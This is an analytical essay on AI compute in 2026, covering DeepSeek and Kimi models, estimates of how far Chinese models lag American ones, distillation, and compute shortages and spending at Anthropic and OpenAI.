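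Slow links are especially a problem for a mixture of experts, because one token's experts may be on several servers. Without a fix, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips exchange data for one batch while they compute another. The solution also required 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, which left 15% fewer for arithmetic.

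The other methods are harder to attribute to export controls. An American laboratory with unrestricted H100s would also have wanted 8-bit training and attention that uses less memory, since both save money on any chip. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovation, because its reported 50,000 chips would have put it within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If that figure is right, DeepSeek lacked fast connections more than chips, and scarcity explains little beyond the communication methods.

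### On the trend or ahead of it

Amodei argues instead that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" nine to twelve months before he wrote in January 2025. He therefore expected a model of the same quality to cost three to four times less by then. He also judges V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two in compute, which doubles the expected cost reduction.

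Amodei's argument depends on his estimates of the yearly rate and of V3's quality. The table varies both. Its alternative rates are the low and high ends of the range that Bengio and colleagues cite for algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so the table allows for seven to ten months of progress, which is Amodei's figure for how much older the American models were than V3.

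| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving if V3 equalled Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 was worth half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 3 to 3.6 times |
| Fourfold | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| Sixfold | 2.8 to 4.5 times | 5.7 to 8.9 times |

If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper. That is roughly on the trend if Amodei is right about both the rate and V3's quality. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it may have been as much as four times cheaper than the trend predicts. The test scores in *DeepSeek-R1* don't settle which model was better. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME against Sonnet's 16.0%, but solved 42.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified against Sonnet's 50.8%. A fourfold lead over the trend would be a real achievement, equal to about a year of progress at Amodei's rate, but far smaller than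 the several-hundredfold saving the headlines implied.

### Cheaper training and the demand for chips

Even a large saving in training costs does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. In Amodei's example, $10 million of training produces a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks, and $100 million produces one that solves 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million. A laboratory could keep the other $5 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach about 46%. Amodei expects laboratories to spend even more, because each dollar buys more capability and more capable models are so valuable.

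Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. It does not hold for every product. Halving the price of capability raises total spending only if buyers more than double the amount they buy. A company satisfied with the 40% model would need half the chips, and the investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were in effect betting that most companies would soon be in that position.

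So far they have been wrong. Frontier training compute and the cost of a training run have both kept growing, with exceptions such as GPT-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model of April 2026 needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when working with a million tokens of text. DeepSeek used the improvement to offer million-token inputs routinely and to make longer tasks practical, both of which take more compute.

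Growing demand for chips does not prove that the country with more chips will win the AI race. But DeepSeek published its methods along with its models, so American laboratories could use those methods with their larger supplies of chips and keep their advantage in effective compute.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek kept finding ways to save compute. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one. In V3.2, released in December 2025, a small component that uses little compute first selects the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the main attention calculation then covers only about one 64th of them. DeepSeek also increased its post-training compute to more than 10% of the amount used for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports results comparable to GPT-5's, and a high-compute variant reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International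 Mathematical Olympiad.

That counts against one of Amodei's predictions. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because the technique was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Almost a year later, DeepSeek was still close behind.

The same paper also provides some of the best evidence that compute is the binding constraint, because it comes from the company that had supposedly refuted that claim. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening, and that open models were held back by too little post-training compute. They attributed V3.2's narrower world knowledge to its smaller total training compute and planned to fix this with more pretraining rather than a new algorithm.

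The result, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek had therefore tripled its pretraining compute in sixteen months, while the frontier trend would have multiplied it by more than eight. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that the new model was still only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Better methods must have made up for much of the missing compute, perhaps with some help from distillation.

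DeepSeek was still short of compute when it had to serve customers. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. V4-Pro uses less than four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, so the difference in computation alone would not explain the price gap.

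DeepSeek has since tried to get more chips from Huawei. The Daily Star reports that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described progress in refining a DeepSeek model on Huawei hardware but noted that Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering them in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek currently "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs", and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by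 2027 or 2028.

Amodei was right that efficiency would not end the demand for chips, but he was too confident about controlling their supply. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion. SemiAnalysis now estimates the trade in smuggled servers at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. He also expected several American companies to have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and asked whether China would get millions too. By the end of 2025, the five largest American owners averaged about two million H100-equivalents each. All of China had about two million, a third of them smuggled, and DeepSeek shared that total with every other Chinese developer.

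## Kimi K3 and the distance between Chinese and American models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, draws on the same limited national supply of chips as DeepSeek. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked the model behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The United States has seven to ten times as much compute as China, so a Chinese model that close to the frontier needs explaining, though how much depends on how far behind it really was.

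### How Moonshot trained K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Like V3, it is a mixture of experts, but a sparser one. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). In a standard design, each layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers produced. Moonshot changed this so that K3's layers can draw selectively on earlier ones. Moonshot says that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, its July 2025 model.

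*Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, states that K2 had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's launch post for K3 gave no token count. K3's pretraining would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it used as many tokens as K2, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ if it used twice as many. On these assumptions, Moonshot increased its training compute three- to sixfold in a year, about as fast as the frontier, but still used only 2% to 4% as much as Grok 4 took.

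K3 is therefore weak evidence that clever methods can replace chips. Its 2.5-fold gain in efficiency is near the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues cite for a year of progress, and the rest of the improvement probably came from a bigger training run. K3 also needs a lot of hardware to run. At four bits per parameter it takes up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200s, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out, did not discount K3 the way DeepSeek had discounted R1.

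| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

Differences of a few points in these scores mean little. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, often with different software around each model. In at least one test, an older Claude model answered whenever Fable 5 refused. Moonshot also conceded that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two American models.

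Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and no new pretraining. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Outside tests also show an improvement. *JFinBench* (2026) found K3.1 Pro 3.5 points better than K3 on Japanese financial exams. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its general index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three American flagships at 53, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

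### Three months or nine

Capability lag is the time between a leading model and a follower's model reaching the same level of capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Counted from that release, K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access, 64 days behind when it published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

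The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so its length depends partly on when it is measured. Lags of the same length can also cover different amounts of progress. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, yet each gap corresponds to about three months.

Extrapolating a trend can also mislead. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the shrinking gap on one index and projected, not very seriously, a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for the same date. Dborin had found a steady lag of just under five months on 18 separate benchmarks.

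Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and reports that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It resamples the scores to allow for error, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If an open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

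These lags are for open-weight models, but the lag for Chinese models has been much the same in 2026. The best open models are Chinese, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day in April.

Estimates of the lag are longer when developers could not have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may have trained towards the public tests, or bought training data for the skills those tests measure. Using tests in five fields, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek had estimated three to six. CAISI's method also gives a model more credit for solving hard tasks than easy ones.

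For hacking, the figures fall between those extremes. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. One benchmark alone would have given a very different answer, because GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's preliminary cyber score for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wide margin of error.

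In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured leading open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, it found that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had roughly held (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The result is more impressive because Moonshot had removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

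In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates the gap at six to nine months but gives no method. His estimate is a judgement about whole laboratories, which have models that the public cannot test.

### Models the public has not seen

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that anyone could now download a Chinese model with similarly strong hacking abilities. An index that includes only publicly available models would show a shorter lag because it would start counting later than April.

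Nathan Lambert thinks faster releases are probably the main reason Chinese models look so close to American ones. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that Z.ai likely releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese developers use that time to keep improving their scores. If American laboratories hold a finished model three months longer than Chinese ones do, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six.

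A company choosing a model to buy can ignore models that Anthropic has not released. But a race to superintelligence would depend on the best model inside each laboratory, especially if that model was already helping to build the next one. The lag between public models therefore understates the gap in such a race.

### From a compute ratio to months

The formula that gave the lead times for Anthropic's paper can also turn China's compute deficit into an expected lag. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms do not improve, making up a tenfold deficit takes about 1.4 years, or 17 months:

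$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.4\ \text{years}$$

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, which is within the range of published estimates, and that both countries get the improvement at the same time. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year:

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln (5 \times 3)} \approx 0.85\ \text{years}$$

A tenfold compute deficit now puts China about ten months behind, and a sevenfold deficit about nine. The formula can also be solved for the compute ratio that would produce each observed lag.

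| How the lag was estimated | Lag in months | Matching compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One public index, December 2026 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 3.9 to 4.9 |
| Dan Wang's judgement, November 2026 | 6 to 9 | 3.9 to 7.6 |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 | 6.1 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 6.1 to 9.6 |

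Chinese models trail American ones on private benchmarks and in CAISI's tests by about as much as China's compute deficit predicts. Wang's figures of a sevenfold deficit and a lag of six to nine months are also consistent with each other. The mismatch is mostly on public benchmarks, where Chinese laboratories perform as though they had two to four times less compute than American ones, rather than seven to ten times less.

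Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which fits the 17-month result. But he also says that advances in one country quickly spread to the other. If so, the lead should be nearer ten months, because the follower benefits from better algorithms as well as more chips. Alexander thinks Chinese planners have accepted a gap of one to two years in models and hope to win on applications, in which case they are doing better than they planned.

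The conversion assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries, that better algorithms reach both at once, and that benchmark scores depend only on effective compute. Its most doubtful assumption is that the ratio between the two countries' stocks of chips is also the ratio between their largest training runs. Each country divides its chips among many companies, and each company divides its own among research, training and serving users.

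### Individual training runs

Epoch AI's data allow a more direct comparison because they include estimates of some models' training compute along with those models' scores on Epoch's index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
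| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If shared algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, it explains a factor of only 1.7 over that period and leaves a factor of nearly seven unexplained. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the index scores have error bars of several points, but Epoch AI is more confident about the figures for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

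The compute deficit in single training runs was therefore at least as large as the national one, so the national ratio does not exaggerate the puzzle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is evidence against the explanation that Chinese researchers are more efficient, because it is an American model that used about as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored about as well. Alexander likewise found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that Chinese methods save more compute than American ones. Small models that come out after large ones seem to do well whichever country they come from, possibly because their developers can learn from the large models' answers.

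Having plenty of chips does not guarantee a good model either. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, nearly twice K3's lag at release.

### What distillation can transfer

American companies and officials often attribute the small gap to distillation of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the text on which it pretrained K2. That is too little to have replaced pretraining but would have been plenty for post-training, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 samples in the main supervised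 stage of R1.

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The smaller model learned ways of reasoning from R1's answers that it would have needed far more compute to discover through trial and error.

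Distillation is less useful for making a model better than its teacher. Both K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 improved on their predecessors through more reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, programs that check the answers, and chips to run millions of attempts. "One does not simply 'distill' RL environments," Lambert writes. Distillation also takes time, and a laboratory can't start until a stronger model is available. K3.1 Pro came out 52 days after the American model it equalled, which left very little time to collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot must already have had most of the work under way, although it could have been learning from older Claude models.

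Lambert therefore doubts that distillation is the main factor, but mentions a recent paper that shows simple ways to extract a closed model's hidden reasoning, and wonders why American laboratories haven't fixed the problem. How much distillation helps is still uncertain, because copied answers also circulate on the web and end up in training data without anyone querying Claude. If American laboratories blocked the extraction and Chinese models then fell further behind on reasoning tasks, that would be much better evidence of distillation's effect than the number of fraudulent accounts.

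Gaming the benchmarks probably explains some of the difference between results on public and private tests. Lambert thinks Z.ai cares slightly more about public scores than American laboratories do, partly because those scores affect its share price. GLM-5.3 is also text-only and probably narrower than its American rivals, so its developers could concentrate on the skills that customers pay for. But it can do real work. In a test by Epoch AI, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

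### Papers, people and rented chips

Published research helps Moonshot. K3 uses versions of DeepSeek's compressed memory and of Muon, a training method that researchers outside China had published. But the ten-month figure is already based on the assumption that both countries share every improvement in algorithms. Published research can therefore explain the remaining part of the lag only if China gets more from American papers than America gets from Chinese ones. That seems unlikely now that the leading American laboratories keep most of their methods secret while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs.

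Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including what their former laboratory tried without success. Yao Shunyu, for example, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. But many Chinese researchers move to American laboratories, as Wang notes, so these moves probably widen the gap overall. Chinese laboratories can also buy some of the same expertise. Lambert reports that American data companies sell them training tasks, possibly the same ones American laboratories use, though the size of this trade is very uncertain.

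Chips rented abroad, which the national ratios leave out, have a more predictable effect. If they increased China's compute by half, a sevenfold deficit would fall to less than fivefold, and the expected lag would fall from nine months to seven. The American rule of November 2026 may remove much of that rented capacity.

How each side divides its compute matters about as much. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took a larger share of research compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI. If a Chinese laboratory had a tenth of an American laboratory's research compute but divided it as those two companies did, its final run could be between an eighth and a quarter as large as the American one. The expected lag would then be six to nine months instead of ten.

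American laboratories also use much of their compute to serve users, about half in OpenAI's case. This narrows the gap in training compute only if Chinese laboratories use a smaller share of theirs that way. They may have done so when few people outside China used their models, but Lin Junyang's complaint that daily demand stretched Alibaba to its limit suggests that growing use has started to take compute away from training at Chinese laboratories too.

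## The shortage of compute at American laboratories in 2026

Lin Junyang complained that serving users left Alibaba too little compute for research, and OpenAI also reported a shortage. In the spring of 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and giving up projects because it did not have enough compute, according to Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more chips than any Chinese laboratory, and export controls do not stop them from buying more. If they were also short, compute was limiting the leading laboratories as well as those behind them.

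### Rationed users and rising rents

Anthropic's customers were among the first to notice the shortage. The company told subscribers they would reach usage limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million a week. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally made its coding assistant worse at least three times while trying to free up capacity.

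Much of the new demand came from agents, which can work for hours on a single request. A software engineer running several of them can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly token use quadrupled between January and March, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*.

Rental prices rose as well. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Tunguz's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) reports that Blackwell rents had risen 48% in 60 days. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its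 prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Rents were still rising in the summer, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*.

Companies' spending is better evidence of a shortage than their statements, since a shortage is a convenient excuse for poor service. In November, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock-market listing and reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the filing attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have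 made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the shortage was expensive but did not cause the loss by itself.

Anthropic rents compute from a competitor, SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX charges $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium. xAI could rent out a whole data centre because it had too little use for it, so compute was not its binding constraint.

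Researchers inside the richest companies also competed for chips. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern language models. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its cloud customers and other products use much of it.

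### Outbidding everyone else

According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and much else. A laboratory that can pay enough can therefore get more compute without anyone making more chips.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, and that growth depends on every step of the supply chain.

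### From chip factory to power supply

The supply chain starts with advanced processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that capacity for TSMC's 3-nanometre process was tight, and that new Blackwell systems would not arrive until June or July. Tunguz cites a Bank of America forecast that demand for AI compute will exceed supply through 2029. New factories are under construction, but Second Thoughts reports that many people expect AI to use most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. Manufacturers would have little capacity left to switch from phones and other products.

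Packaging, the next step, joins the processor and its stacks of memory into one unit. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that packaging and memory were growing bottlenecks that affected cloud prices and access to chips. A delay in packaging is especially disruptive because it holds up processors and memory that are already finished.

High-bandwidth memory is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in computers, and competes with other kinds for factory space. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM were approaching four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators postponed projects as a result. An analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to take more than half of all DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. On that forecast,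 the shortage would not ease in 2027, and AI would have little room to increase its share afterwards, since taking all the remaining DRAM would increase its supply by only 45%.

Data centres take longer to build than chips take to arrive. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Amazon aimed to have about 1 gigawatt running within the year, and Epoch AI expects the rest of the new capacity to arrive over several years. Installing servers in a finished building is much quicker. It took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The slow part is bringing together land, power, builders, lenders and a customer, which The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* compares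 to matchmaking. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres.

A Stanford course page names energy as the current bottleneck, because energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. Those averages are a poor guide to what one company can get. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company expects it to grow from 1.9 gigawatts to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI struggles to get enough power to particular sites on time. Gas turbines, which can supply a data centre before the grid does, became more expensive in early 2026, as did chips and memory. The AI Futures Project expected the United States to find enough power by 2027 or 2028. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips.

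### The money

By 10 November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The $70.7 billion is about four times the annual rate of that spending, and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

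Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of the obligations before the end of 2030. It had $131 billion on hand in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and its proposed share sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Together these cover a little over 40% of that amount, and customers, lenders or new investors must provide the rest. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time, a mismatch that Kahn considers a serious risk to Anthropic's profit margins (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

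The companies that build the data centres are also spending heavily. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Amazon had negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, and that Google lost about half a trillion dollars in market value over its spending. Once the leading laboratories have taken over most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if investment more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects the leaders' compute growth to slow within a few years.

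The shortage eased in late November. Parekh reported that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by nearly 30%. Anthropic may have been replacing expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity it had ordered earlier. Brokers also said that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The new American rule against serving Chinese customers abroad may free more chips. If rents continue to fall in 2027, Bank of America's forecast of a shortage through 2029 will look wrong.

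### How a laboratory divides its chips

Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and that only about a tenth of its research spending went to final training runs. By 2025, inference was taking about half of OpenAI's compute. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI has not published how it is dividing its compute in 2026, so the table is based on the assumption that inference still takes half and that final training runs still take a tenth of the rest.

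| Use of compute | 2025 | 2026, if the shares stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $8 billion | $25 billion |
| Experiments and other research | $7.2 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Final training runs | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion |

In principle, a laboratory should move chips between inference and research until an extra hour of chip time is worth the same in each. An hour of inference earns money immediately, while an hour of experiments may improve a model that comes out next year. When customer demand jumps, inference becomes more valuable, and the laboratory moves chips to it from research unless it limits usage, raises prices or rents more chips. Anthropic limited usage and rented more chips. Its limits were tightest at peak hours, so it may have had chips to spare for research at night.

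### Too few chips for whom?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the Blackwell systems in its study could generate if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. These systems made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of long agent tasks, they could generate only 500 million, because longer inputs need more computation and more reading from memory.

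Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could meet all of it if requests were short, but perhaps not if most came from agents. Demand is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, even the fivefold surplus for short requests would disappear in about 18 months.

A shortage of compute for customers need not slow the development of more advanced AI. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half for customers and half for research. A year later it has 400 units, but meeting all its customers' demand at the old price would take 500. If it again reserves half for research, it can meet only 40% of that demand and customers will complain, but its research compute will have quadrupled. If it gives customers 350 units instead, research gets 50, the same as the year before. The laboratories may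 therefore have imposed the usage limits of 2026 to protect their research.

A shortage of compute for serving users is easier to fix than a shortage for training. A laboratory can serve users from older chips and separate sites, which is much harder to do with a large training run. Better methods also lower the cost of serving. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, so a model that is expensive to serve now will soon be cheap. But by then laboratories will be trying to build a better model, and the experiments for it will need more compute.

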